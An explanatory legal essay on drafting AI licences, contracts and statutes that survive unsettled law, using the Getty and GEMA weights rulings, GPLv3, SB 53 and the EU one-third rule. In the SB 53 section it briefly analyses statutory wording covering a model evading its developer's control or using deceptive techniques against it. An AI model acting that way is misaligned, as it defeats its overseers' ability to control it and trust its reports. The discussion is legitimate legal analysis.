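# Fallback provisions for writing AI rules that hold under unresolved legal questions

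## What the texts are and why they depend on unsettled law

A fallback provision is a term in a legal text that sets out what applies if another term fails. Contracts, wills and statutes have long contained such terms. They matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because legislators, companies and governments are writing rules for it before courts have settled the law those rules depend on. For example, a licence may forbid a customer to pass on a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The scope of that ban depends on whether anyone can own those numbers.

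A legal assumption is a point that must be true in law for a clause to have its intended effect. All legal texts rest on some, and most are so safe that nobody notices them. The unsafe ones in AI fall into three groups. Questions of authorship and ownership concern whether anyone holds copyright, or another property right, in a model's weights or outputs. Questions of agency concern whether an AI agent's acts bind the person or company it acts for. An AI agent is a system that can place orders or send messages without a person approving each step. Questions of liability concern who pays when an AI system causes harm, and under which body of law.

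### Four kinds of instrument

An instrument is any text meant to bind or guide conduct. Most AI rules appear in four kinds of instrument, which differ in who writes them and who can enforce them.

A legislature writes a statute, which binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. Regulators, prosecutors or (where the statute allows) private plaintiffs enforce it. Courts can strike down parts of it.

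A frontier safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models. It covers the developer's own conduct, and the developer can usually amend it, so by itself it binds hardly anyone. It can gain legal force if a statute requires the developer to follow it, a consumer-protection agency treats a broken public promise as deception, or a customer writes it into a contract.

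A model licence sets out a developer's terms for using, changing or passing on a model, and binds those who accept it. The developer can enforce the licence by suing for breach of contract or, if the developer holds copyright in the model, for infringement. In contract, the developer can generally sue only someone who agreed to the terms, but for infringement it can also sue someone who copied the model without agreeing to them.

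A compute agreement governs access to large-scale computing for AI or sets limits on it. An agreement between companies is a commercial contract, which a court or an arbitrator enforces. An agreement between states is closer to a treaty and binds only the governments that join. Courts can rarely compel a state without its consent, so those governments rely on inspections and on the threat that if one stops complying, the others will too.

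The same ruling can affect these texts very differently. For example, a decision that nobody owns model weights would undermine a licence based on copyright but would not affect a compute agreement based on chip counts.

### Four techniques in one contractor's agreement

The drafting techniques are older than AI, and an ordinary contract can illustrate them. Suppose a company hires a freelance designer to draw a logo and the illustrations for a product manual, and the company wants the copyright. Under US law, the person who creates a work normally owns the copyright, but the hiring party counts as the author of a "work made for hire".

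For a freelancer's work the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire* lists four conditions: the work falls into one of nine categories, there is a written agreement, the agreement expressly calls the work made for hire, and all parties sign. The categories include translations, tests, atlases, parts of films and "supplementary works", a term that covers pictorial illustrations. The drawings for the manual probably qualify. The logo probably does not. Clients will not pay a lawyer to sort every drawing, as the lawyer Mitchell (2020), in *Work Made for Hire … or Not*, points out, so the form has to produce the same owner either way. Its main terms might read:

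> *Work.* "Work" means everything the Designer makes for the Client under this agreement, whether or not copyright protects it.
>
> *Ownership.* The Work is a work made for hire. To the extent that it is not, the Designer hereby assigns all copyright in it to the Client. To the extent that the law does not allow that assignment, the Designer hereby grants the Client an exclusive, perpetual and worldwide licence to use the Work, with the right to sublicense.
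>
> *Severability.* If a court finds any term of this agreement void or unenforceable, the other terms stay in force.
>
> *Status.* Nothing in this agreement is an admission that the Designer is an employee of the Client.

The entry for "Work" is a neutral definition, meaning it applies however a court in any country answers a disputed legal question. If the drafter had written "the copyrighted designs" instead, a ruling that the logo was too simple for copyright would have removed the logo from the contract, along with any duty to deliver it.

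The ownership term contains a fallback clause, which states what applies if the first-choice provision fails or becomes unavailable. The event that activates the clause is its trigger. The California Department of General Services' *Work for Hire Agreement*, a template for state agencies, has the same structure without the licence step. Its trigger is broad, since the assignment applies if "for any reason" the work does not qualify as work for hire. Statutes can also contain fallback clauses. The law professor Dorf, in *Coercing the Judiciary, Hypothetically and Kansas-Style*, calls them fallback laws. He counts severability as a fallback in practice, because it substitutes the original law minus its invalid part.

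A severability clause keeps the rest of a text in force if one part is invalid. It would not help with the logo. The made-for-hire label is legal but does not apply to the logo, and striking it out would leave the company with a valid contract and no copyright. Even when a term is illegal, the clause does not always decide whether the rest of a contract survives. Movsesian (1995) explains in *Severability in Statutes and Contracts* that US courts drop an illegal term and enforce the remainder only if they find that the term was not essential to the exchange, and they may look beyond the written words to decide this.

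The status term is a reservation clause, which says that nothing in the text decides or concedes a disputed question. It controls what the signatures can prove but cannot change what a statute provides. Under California's Labor Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, anyone who contracts to create a commissioned work under a signed made-for-hire term is an employee if the client obtains all the copyright. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel notes in *Employment Law Issues to Consider Before Including Work Made for Hire Clauses* that this rule governs workers' compensation and that the state's unemployment insurance code also affects such contracts. The company could therefore owe an employer's duties to someone whom both sides call a freelancer.

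The fallback to assignment does not help here either, because the made-for-hire term has worked and so the fallback is never triggered. Where California law or a similar state law applies, Mitchell's solution is to have the contractor assign the copyright and to leave the made-for-hire wording out of the contract. The California Department of General Services restricts its template to separate legal entities such as corporations, presumably for the same reason.

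Even where every step works, some are more valuable than others. An author or the author's heirs can in some circumstances end a transfer of copyright decades later, but the U.S. Copyright Office notes that this right does not exist for works made for hire. The licence step exists for countries such as Germany, where an author cannot transfer copyright except through inheritance but can grant an exclusive right of use, according to the English translation of the German Copyright Act on the Federal Ministry of Justice website. An assignment that is valid in New York therefore fails in Munich, where the licence takes effect instead.

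In Germany, the company gets a narrower right than ownership. The holder of an exclusive right of use needs the author's consent to grant further rights unless the two have agreed otherwise, which is why the sample mentions sublicensing. The designer can also demand equitable pay. Choosing another law, such as New York's, does not by itself avoid that rule. The rule still applies if German law would have governed without the choice, or to the extent that the contract covers significant use in Germany.

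### "Agree to assign" and "hereby assign"

The word "hereby" in the sample matters more than it seems to. In 1988 Mark Holodniy joined Stanford University as a research fellow and signed a form with the words "I agree to assign", covering certain inventions he might make there. He then worked for some months at Cetus, a small Californian company, to learn a technique for copying DNA. Cetus first had him sign a visitor's agreement that read "I will assign and do hereby assign". He and Cetus employees devised a way to measure HIV in blood. Stanford applied for patents in 1992 and obtained a further written assignment from him in 1995. Roche, which had meanwhile bought the relevant part of Cetus, went on to sell HIV test kits, and Stanford sued it for infringement in 2005.

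The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, decided *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2009) on the verbs in the agreements. It read "agree to assign" as a promise to transfer rights later, and "do hereby assign" as a present transfer of future inventions, which needed no further act once an invention existed. Legal title had therefore passed to Cetus by the time Stanford filed its application, and Holodniy had no rights left to assign in 1995. His promise to Stanford not to sign conflicting agreements may have given the university a claim against him, but not his share of the patents. Because all co-owners must normally join an infringement suit, the court ordered Stanford's case dismissed.

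Stanford also argued that the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which allocates rights in federally funded inventions, gave it title whatever Holodniy had signed. Justice Breyer described the Act as a ladder, with the funded institution first, then the government, then the inventor. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011), seven justices rejected Stanford's argument and two dissented. The majority reasoned that the Act lets an institution "retain" title, and nobody can retain what they do not already have. The Act's fallback sequence therefore depended on a legal assumption of its own, that the university already owned the invention.

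The Supreme Court did not endorse the distinction between the two phrases, although the case is well known for it. The majority said in a footnote that it would not review the lower court's reading of the contracts, because the Court had not agreed to hear that question. Breyer, dissenting, thought that the lower court had made "too much of too little". He wrote that when Holodniy signed Stanford's form, patent law appears to have treated both phrases as giving only an equitable interest (a claim short of legal ownership), and that Stanford's claim came first. The Federal Circuit did not adopt its stricter rule until 1991.

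If Breyer was right about the older law, the form was adequate when it was signed and became inadequate three years later. A careful check of the law in 1988 would not have revealed the problem, but adding "and hereby assign" would have avoided it. Stanford may not have wanted those words, since its policy at the time was to leave rights with inventors where possible.

The Federal Circuit applied the same rule in *Omni MedSci, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2021), holding that a University of Michigan bylaw under which certain patents "shall be the property of the University" did not by itself transfer them. The court added that present-tense wording, or its absence, need not settle every case. Adding more backup terms may not be enough, because a backup helps only if it does not share the weakness of the term it backs up. Damon, Specht and Ferrill (2018), in *Employment Agreement That Included a “Will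 Assign” Provision, a Trust Provision*, report on an earlier ruling about an employment contract with a promise to assign, a trust provision and a quitclaim (a surrender of claims). The court found that all three together had not transferred ownership to the employer.

These are patent rulings, and a court reading a copyright clause need not follow them. Still, a drafter loses nothing by using the present tense. In the California template, the contractor "hereby irrevocably transfers and assigns" the rights. A sample in the Kernochan Center's *Exclusive Use Clauses*, a collection from Columbia Law School, instead uses "you agree to give" and takes effect when a court determines that the work is not made for hire. A client with that clause may need a judgment before the fallback starts, and then perhaps another signature to transfer the rights.

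### Void, unenforceable and preempted

Lawyers use several words for a term that does not work, and the differences affect what a fallback clause has to cover.

A void term never has legal effect, while a voidable one is valid until someone with the right to set it aside does so. The Federal Circuit relied on that difference in the Stanford case, reasoning that a breach of the Bayh-Dole Act's conditions may let the government take title to a patent, but title stays where it was until the government acts. A term can also be void in part. Under a California statute that Stanford invoked without success, a contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession is void "to that extent", so the rest may survive.

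An unenforceable term is one that a court will not make anyone perform. Movsesian notes that a contract may be lawful to make yet unenforceable because it violates a policy that judges recognise, though courts often use "illegal" and "contrary to public policy" interchangeably. The parties can still honour an unenforceable term, and many do, sometimes because they do not know that no court would force them to.

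Preemption occurs when federal law displaces a state law or a claim under it. A state AI statute can be clearly written and within the state's ordinary powers and still be preempted because Congress has legislated on the same subject, possibly years later. The state's text usually remains on the books and may take effect again if Congress repeals the federal law. The effect is easier to miss in a contract, where a promise may be valid but the licensor cannot sue over a breach because federal law displaces the state-law claim.

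All three labels describe a term's status under a particular law. A ban on working for a competitor can be void in California while a court in another state enforces or shortens it. Movsesian records some courts cutting such a ban from twenty-five years to two. If a clause takes effect when a term is "invalid", it is therefore unclear where the term must be invalid and whether preemption counts. The California Department of General Services template covers terms found "illegal or unenforceable". A drafter who also wants to cover a preempted claim should say so, and should state whether a term that fails in one country stays in force in the others.

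## Finding the legal assumptions in a draft

A drafter can choose between these techniques only after finding out which terms are at risk. The way to find out is to go through the draft and list its legal assumptions, in four steps:

1. Pick out each operative clause, meaning one that imposes a duty, grants a right or attaches a consequence to something.
2. Complete the sentence "This clause works only if, in law, ..." and write down every ending that matters.
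3. Next to each ending, name who could decide otherwise. It may be an appeal court, a foreign court, a legislature, a regulator or the other party to the contract.
4. Write down what the client or the public would lose if they did.

Assumptions are often found in words that seem descriptive but state a legal conclusion, such as "owner", "copy", "agent", "employee" and "lawful". The list should also include fallback clauses, because they can rest on assumptions of their own, as the Bayh-Dole Act's did. The list could be endless, since every contract assumes that courts enforce contracts. A drafter can therefore leave out anything that no identifiable body is likely to change.

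### Four kinds of uncertainty

The right technique for each entry depends on why the law is uncertain.

Courts have not ruled on many legal questions about AI. A neutral definition usually works best for these questions, because there is little basis for predicting a ruling and a definition built on facts does not depend on one. For example, "the file that contains the model's parameters" means the same thing before and after a ruling. If signing the text might look like taking a side, the drafter can add a reservation clause.

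Courts in different countries may also disagree, and each answer is then correct in its own territory, perhaps permanently. A fallback clause that takes effect "if a court holds" something works poorly here, because one court has already held it and another has held the opposite. The trigger should operate country by country, like the licence step in the logo contract. A neutral definition that avoids the disputed word is simpler still, if the drafter can write one.

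Sometimes the provision itself is at risk. For example, a court may find that a state legislature had no power to enact it. Better definitions rarely fix that, so the drafter needs a severability clause and, if losing the provision would leave a serious gap, a fallback clause to fill it.

Finally, the law may be settled now but change later. This happened to Stanford's invention form if Justice Breyer was right that its wording was adequate in 1988. The drafter has to decide whether the text should follow such a change. The text can then refer to the law as it stands on a given date or as amended from time to time, or it can contain a fallback clause that the change triggers.

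### A worked example: model weights as a "copy"

Suppose a picture library licenses photographs to an AI developer for three years. The library does not want the developer to go on benefiting from the photographs afterwards, so its lawyer writes:

> *Weights.* The weights of any model trained on the Pictures are a copy of the Pictures. When this licence ends, the Developer must delete every copy. Nobody may use or distribute a copy without the Library's consent.

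The duty to delete is fairly safe because the developer has agreed to it, and two parties can generally define "copy" as they like between themselves. The ban on use and distribution is much weaker because it also covers people who have signed nothing, such as a company that downloads the weights from a public website. The library could stop that company only by suing for copyright infringement, and the claim would succeed only if the weights are a copy under copyright law, whatever the licence calls them. Whether anyone owns the weights themselves is a separate question. Two courts ruled on related points a week apart in November 2025.

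### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, alleged that Stability AI had taken millions of pictures from Getty's websites to train Stable Diffusion, its model for generating images from text. Getty had dropped much of its case by the time the High Court of Justice gave judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). It dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that any of the training took place in the UK, and it dropped its copyright claim about the model's outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples in evidence.

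The remaining copyright claim concerned imports and distribution. UK law restricts commercial dealings in an article that the dealer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training involved storing copies of its pictures on servers, which would have been an infringement in the UK, and that this was enough to make the resulting weights an infringing copy. It did not argue that the weights contained the pictures. Stability replied that an "article" must be a physical object, and that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point.

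Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument that an "article" must be a physical object. The Act dates from 1988, before cloud storage, but it treats storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying, so she read "article" to include electronic copies.

Stability won on the other point. The judge drew on an earlier case about a memory chip that held a copyrighted work for a fraction of a second. The chip was an infringing copy only while it held the work. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy. An expert had pointed out that one training dataset was about 220 terabytes, while the weights fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file.

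The experts also agreed that the model can produce images nearly identical to ones in its training data, which engineers call memorisation. Getty did not claim that the weights contained any of its works in this way, and the judge saw no evidence that they did.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, Germany's music collecting society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Unlike Getty, GEMA claimed that its works were in the weights of the models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

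The Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht, or LG, München I) agreed after comparing the original lyrics with the models' answers to simple prompts. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, and considered it irrelevant that the models held them only as probability values. Memorisation legally counts as reproduction, according to an editorial headnote to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), because the work has a fixed physical form and people can perceive it indirectly.

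OpenAI relied on a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but not the training itself. The law firm CMS explains that the exception covers only the extraction of abstract information, whereas training had put the lyrics themselves into the model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, although OpenAI had argued that users were.

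Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court interpreted reproduction too broadly by including incidental memorisation, and that this defeats the purpose of the exception.

The same court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some of the data in a recording but still contains the song. The court also applied US law to training in the United States and found infringement there too. The order in LG München I (2026) covers copying done there for training, so a developer cannot count on avoiding a German court by training abroad.

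### How far the rulings conflict

The Suno ruling conflicts less with the Getty judgment than The Freelance suggests when it describes the ruling as a direct contradiction. Getty accepted that the weights did not contain its pictures, while GEMA persuaded the Munich court that the lyrics were in the weights. Both results could follow from one rule, under which weights are a copy of a work if, and only if, someone can recover the work from them. An English court with the Munich evidence might well reach the same result as the Munich court, since the UK Act covers electronic storage in any medium.

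The two courts still disagree to some extent. The English judge described the weights as purely the product of patterns learnt in training, and a defendant in a memorisation case would quote that. The Munich court treated patterns that reliably reproduce a text as a recording of it.

Neither judgment supports the library's clause as written. The clause covers the weights of any model trained on the Pictures, but even under the Munich reasoning the library would have to show that the model had memorised particular Pictures.

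Both November rulings are under appeal. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a short ruling in December, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on a point on which she said reasonable lawyers may differ. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* said the Court of Appeal would hear the case later the same week in 2026. If Getty wins, weights could be an infringing copy in the UK without containing any picture, which would go further than the Munich ruling. If Getty loses, the question of memorised works may remain open in English law, because Getty's case did not depend on them. The appeal will not settle the claims about training and outputs, which Getty abandoned. The judge had the order record this so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them.

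The OpenAI case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Other courts may also rule. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that Getty has refiled its US case in California, where the training itself is in dispute. In the EU, an adviser to the highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The adviser's opinion does not bind the court, and liability for a model's answers would not necessarily mean that its weights are a copy.

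The entries for the library's clause might therefore look like this:

| The clause works only if, in law, ... | Who could decide otherwise | What the library would lose |
|---|---|---|
| a developer can bind itself to delete weights | Courts applying the law that governs the contract | The duty to delete |
| weights are a copy of pictures that the model has memorised | The Higher Regional Court in Munich; English and US courts | Claims against outsiders over those pictures |
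| weights are a copy of every picture used in training | The High Court in London already has, subject to appeal | Claims against outsiders over most of the pictures |
| an electronic file can be an "article" | Higher courts in the UK | Claims over weights that outsiders import into the UK |

The entries on copying combine two kinds of uncertainty, since some countries have no ruling and others may disagree. A neutral wording suits both:

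> *Weights.* When this licence ends, the Developer must delete the Pictures and the weights of any model trained on them, whether or not the weights are legally a copy of the Pictures. The Developer must not give the weights to anyone who has not agreed in writing to delete them when this licence ends.

The duties no longer depend on the word "copy". The library still has no contract claim against someone who obtains the weights without agreeing to anything, only whatever copyright claim the local courts allow. The new wording also suits the developer better, because by signing the original it would have agreed that its weights were a copy of the pictures, and other photographers could have quoted that against it. The developer might still ask for a reservation clause.

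### Fixed and moving references to other law

Many clauses take part of their content from another law or policy. The reference can be fixed, meaning that text as it stood on a particular date, or moving, meaning that later amendments are included. If the draft does not make clear which, each party may assume the version that suits it.

OpenAI's February 2026 contract to provide AI models for classified work to the US Department of War, the defence department, shows how this can happen. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) reproduces some of the terms. The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". The system will not control autonomous weapons on its own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Another sentence cites a Department directive by its date, 25 January 2023, and requires AI in such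 weapons to be tested before deployment. OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording does not freeze the law as it stood at signing. In their view, "lawful" means lawful at the time of the act. Parties who want to freeze the law use an express freezing clause, found mainly in international investment agreements, and the published terms contain none. They also cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which, by their account, the Supreme Court read savings banks' contractual duty to comply with all applicable statutes as a duty to obey the law as it changed. An OpenAI official wrote that the company had meant the law at the time of signing, but Howard and Versweyveld reply that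 the words do not express that intention.

Howard and Versweyveld are probably right about human control. That limit has no date, and it depends partly on the Department's own policy, so the Department can relax a limit meant to restrain it. The testing sentence is less clear. They treat it as a statement of fact about the directive, but "must undergo" can also be read as a duty, and the date suggests that the parties had one version in mind.

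Some of their other authorities offer weaker support. In a 1911 case, a railway had promised a couple free travel for life, and the Supreme Court held that it could not keep the promise once Congress had banned free passes. The case shows that a contract cannot require what a later law forbids. OpenAI's concern is that a later law might permit something the contract prohibits, in which case the Department could keep to the stricter limit without breaking any law.

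Even an express freezing clause might fail against a government. Howard and Versweyveld point to a doctrine that the United States is not liable for the effects of its general laws on its own contracts. But under *Winstar*, a contract can make the government bear the cost of a change in the law, even though the government keeps the power to make the change. A fixed reference may therefore entitle the other party to money even if it cannot prevent the law from changing.

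On 2 March 2026 OpenAI announced an added term that bans intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, explicitly including tracking them through commercially acquired data. This wording is sturdier because it describes the banned conduct and so depends less on other law. It still begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Department could argue that the ban goes no further than those laws do. The term also names the National Security Act of 1947 and the FISA Act of 1978, but the years are just part of the statutes' names and don't fix which version applies.

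The main risk of a moving reference is that whoever can amend the other law can also change the clause. That may be acceptable if a legislature with no stake in the contract has this power, but it is dangerous if the power belongs to the other party, or to a body that might repeal the rule and leave the clause referring to nothing.

A fixed reference keeps its content but goes out of date. The parties may have to meet an old testing standard alongside a new one, and somebody has to keep a copy of the old text. Fixing a statute's wording does not fix how courts read it. If a licence defined "copy" by the UK Act as it stood on 1 November 2025, the Court of Appeal's decision in the Getty case would probably still affect the licence, because the court would be interpreting the same words. UK courts also generally read statutes in the light of later technology, as the High Court did with cloud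 storage.

A drafter who wants protection against looser rules, but is content to follow stricter ones, can combine the two:

> *Testing.* The Customer must meet each requirement of the Directive as in force on 1 March 2026. If a later version adds a requirement or makes one stricter, the Customer must meet that too.

This works requirement by requirement, so nobody has to judge whether a new version is stricter overall. It can still fail if the new version replaces a test with one that is hard to compare with the original, or forbids something that the old version required. If the borrowed rule is short, copying it into the text is safer.

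## Definitions that work whichever way the question is answered

The logo contract and the picture library's licence both stay neutral by using the phrase "whether or not". This works when the drafter can name the disputed question and the people with duties have signed. The drafter of a public licence or a statute often cannot foresee every question that will come up, or in which country, but can instead define a term by its legal effect, by conduct or by measurement.

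### Defining a term by its legal effect

The GNU General Public License (GPL) lets anyone use, change and share a program, as long as those who pass it on give recipients the same freedoms. Version 2 was written with US law in mind and attached its conditions to "distribution". The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the licence, explains in its *Opinion on Denationalization of Terminology* (2006) that this word caused trouble abroad because in some countries it is a technical term of copyright law, with varying meanings. The Foundation had heard of at least one country where "distribution" might exclude sending software over a network but include moving physical copies between departments of one organisation. In many other countries, the closest term was "making available to the public" or "communicating to the public".

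The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* defines two terms of its own, "propagate" and "convey". People propagate a work when they do something that would make them liable for copyright infringement if they had no permission, but running the work or changing a private copy does not count. To convey a work means to propagate it in a way that enables other people to make or receive copies. The main conditions, such as the duty to supply source code, apply to conveying. A developer who puts a program on a public website therefore conveys it in any country where that act needs the copyright holder's permission, whatever the local statute calls the act.

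The Foundation described the new terms as "factually-based" and hoped that developers without lawyers could apply them. Most of the definition of "convey" fits that description, but "propagate" still depends on copyright law, and conveying a work always involves propagating it. For free software this dependence is deliberate, because the licence is meant to grant permissions, not to restrict acts the law already allows.

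GPLv3's approach suits model weights less well. Suppose a developer releases weights under GPLv3 and a court then holds that nobody has copyright in them. Copying the weights no longer needs permission in that country, so nobody there "propagates" or "conveys" them as the licence defines those words, and none of its conditions apply. The licence also defines "the Program" as a "copyrightable work", so it would have nothing to cover. The definitions still give a clear answer, but the developer loses the benefit of every condition. A developer who wants the duties to survive such a ruling needs a promise in a contract, like the one in the picture library's revised clause.

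A definition by legal effect can also give different answers in different countries. Suppose a model has memorised a GPL program and someone publishes the weights. Under the Munich court's reasoning in the GEMA case, the weights contain a copy of the program, so publishing them probably conveys it. If an English court took a narrower view of what counts as a copy, publishing the same weights would not convey the program in England.

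Creative Commons, which publishes free licences for text, pictures and other works, faced a related problem when it wrote version 4.0. Its earlier definition of a "work" was a long list that included circus acts, but the international licence did not cover the database right. In the EU and a few other places, this right protects the maker of a database separately from copyright. According to *4.0/License subject matter*, Creative Commons' archive of the drafting discussions, people who used a licensed database might therefore have needed another permission without knowing it. The UK government was among the potential users that would not adopt the licences for databases as they stood.

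Version 4.0 licenses "Copyright and Similar Rights", meaning copyright and closely related rights, whatever name a country gives them. This includes the database right, but only where it exists. US law does not recognise that right, so American users do not have to meet the licence's conditions for uses that only this right would restrict.

A contributor to the discussions pointed out that open wording could also cover rights that did not exist yet. If a legislature created a new copyright-like right in 2025, people using works under version 4.0 would already have permission. The same argument would probably apply to a new right in model weights, so a developer who releases weights under version 4.0 may be licensing that right in advance. This protects users, but the developer gives away something that nobody can value yet. Creative Commons limited the risk somewhat in its fourth draft, which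 kept the open-ended definition but returned to a finite list of permitted activities.

Following local law creates uncertainty. One objection in the archive was that a collaborative work such as Wikipedia could involve dozens of countries' laws, and that a cautious user would have to find the strictest. Creative Commons replied that the law of the place of use normally governs, but conceded that this place can be hard to identify online.

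Both organisations rejected using a choice-of-law clause, which selects one country's law for the whole text, to address this. The Free Software Foundation feared that someone would choose a country hostile to free software. Creative Commons thought it unfair to subject users to the law of a distant country, and doubted that courts would always enforce the choice. These objections are weaker for a negotiated contract, where both sides know which law they are accepting.

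### Defining a term by conduct

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, regulates developers of the most capable models. Many of its provisions depend on the term "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute through one of a short list of activities. One is conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack or that, "if the conduct had been committed by a human", would be murder, assault, extortion or theft.

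Crimes such as theft normally require a state of mind, which for theft is generally an intention to deprive the owner of the property. If SB 53 had covered models that "commit theft", a developer could have argued that software has no intentions and so can never steal. The Act instead covers conduct that would be theft if a human had done it, so nobody has to decide whether an AI system can intend anything or commit a crime.

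This leaves a gap, because the same act by a human can be a crime or an accident, depending on intent. Suppose an AI agent that controls a hospital's drug pumps gives 51 patients a fatal dose. A nurse who did this on purpose would be guilty of murder, while a nurse who misread a label probably would not. SB 53 does not specify which nurse to compare the AI to. If we assume the human had the intent the crime requires, every fatal malfunction on this scale qualifies. If a court has to infer intent from the evidence, as it would with a real defendant, the parties are back to arguing about the model's state of mind.

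A drafter can close the gap by specifying what the imagined person knew and wanted:

> "Covered conduct" means anything the System does that would be theft or assault if done by a human who intended the result and knew what the System's inputs showed.

This adopts the wide reading, so it includes accidents. That is reasonable for a duty to assess risks in advance but harsh for a clause that imposes a penalty.

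A rule can also describe the act without naming a crime, for example "transfers money without the owner's consent". Another entry in SB 53's list does this by covering a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, which needs no comparison with a human. The definition of a "critical safety incident" is easier to dispute because one of its four parts covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer. The developer could argue that deceiving someone requires an intention to mislead. The word "techniques" suggests that the legislature meant behaviour, but a phrase such as "produces false reports about its own actions" would have been harder to dispute.

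SB 53 also defines model weights without deciding who owns them. Its definition describes only where the numbers come from and what they do, so the provisions on securing weights apply even if nobody owns them. The Act's definition of "property" is less neutral. It covers "tangible or intangible property", which avoids the argument in the Getty case about whether an electronic file can be an "article", but it does not settle whether anyone owns the file. If a model destroyed weights worth more than $1 billion, their developer could still argue that nobody had lost any property.

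### Defining a term by measurement

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Applying this definition doesn't require deciding whether the model is dangerous or whether it understands anything.

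Section 22757.14 of the Act requires California's Department of Technology to review this definition and two related ones every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The Department must take into account similar thresholds elsewhere and comments from outside groups, along with three criteria that would suit almost any measured definition:

- A developer should be able to tell before training or deploying a model whether the definition will apply.
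- The test should be simple.
- People other than the developer should be able to verify the result.

The 10^26 threshold is simple, and whether a model meets it can usually be determined early. A developer plans its computing budget before a large training run, and the Act covers anyone who has started training and intends to use that much computation. A model that starts below the threshold can still cross it through later fine-tuning. The total is harder for outsiders to verify. They can estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran, but developers often keep these figures private.

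The Act separately defines a "large" developer as one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A company can apply that test each January, and outsiders can usually check the result if the company publishes accounts.

### The European Commission's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Companies often train another company's model further, and the Act does not specify when this makes them the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that a company becomes the provider only if the further training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

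Because it is hard to judge whether a change is significant, the guidelines add a numerical threshold. A company that modifies a model should generally consider itself the provider if the modification used more than a third as many computing operations as training the original model.

The Commission chose a fraction because of how training works. The computing needed is typically proportional to the number of parameters, *N*, multiplied by the number of training examples, *D*. If a modification leaves *N* unchanged, the ratio between the two amounts of computing is simply the ratio between the two amounts of data:

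C(modification) / C(original) = D(modification) / D(original)

Someone modifying a model therefore crosses the threshold by training it on roughly a third as much data as the original developer used, whatever the model's size. A fixed number would have covered light changes to large models and missed heavy changes to small ones.

If the developer has not disclosed the original figure and the modifier cannot estimate it, the guidelines supply a substitute. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^25, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose.

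| Original model | Training operations | Threshold for the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| With systemic risk | Unknown | About 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Without systemic risk | 9 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Without systemic risk | Unknown | About 3.3 × 10^22 |

The substitute usually works against a modifier who lacks the figure. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model in the first row is below the threshold if it knows the original figure. If it does not know the figure and cannot estimate it, it is above the threshold and must notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk. The company therefore has good reason to ask the original developer for the figure, preferably before signing a licence.

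In one situation, a modifier benefits from not knowing how much compute was used to train the original model. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations. If such a model used 6 × 10^24, the true threshold is 2 × 10^24, but a modifier who cannot find out the original figure gets the higher substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24.

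The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still presents the one-third threshold almost as a rule, under which companies that modify a model become providers only in exceptional cases. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a later document from the Commission's AI Office is less definite and ties the obligations to the level of modification and to operational control over the resulting system. A company below one third therefore probably does not become a provider, but this is not certain.

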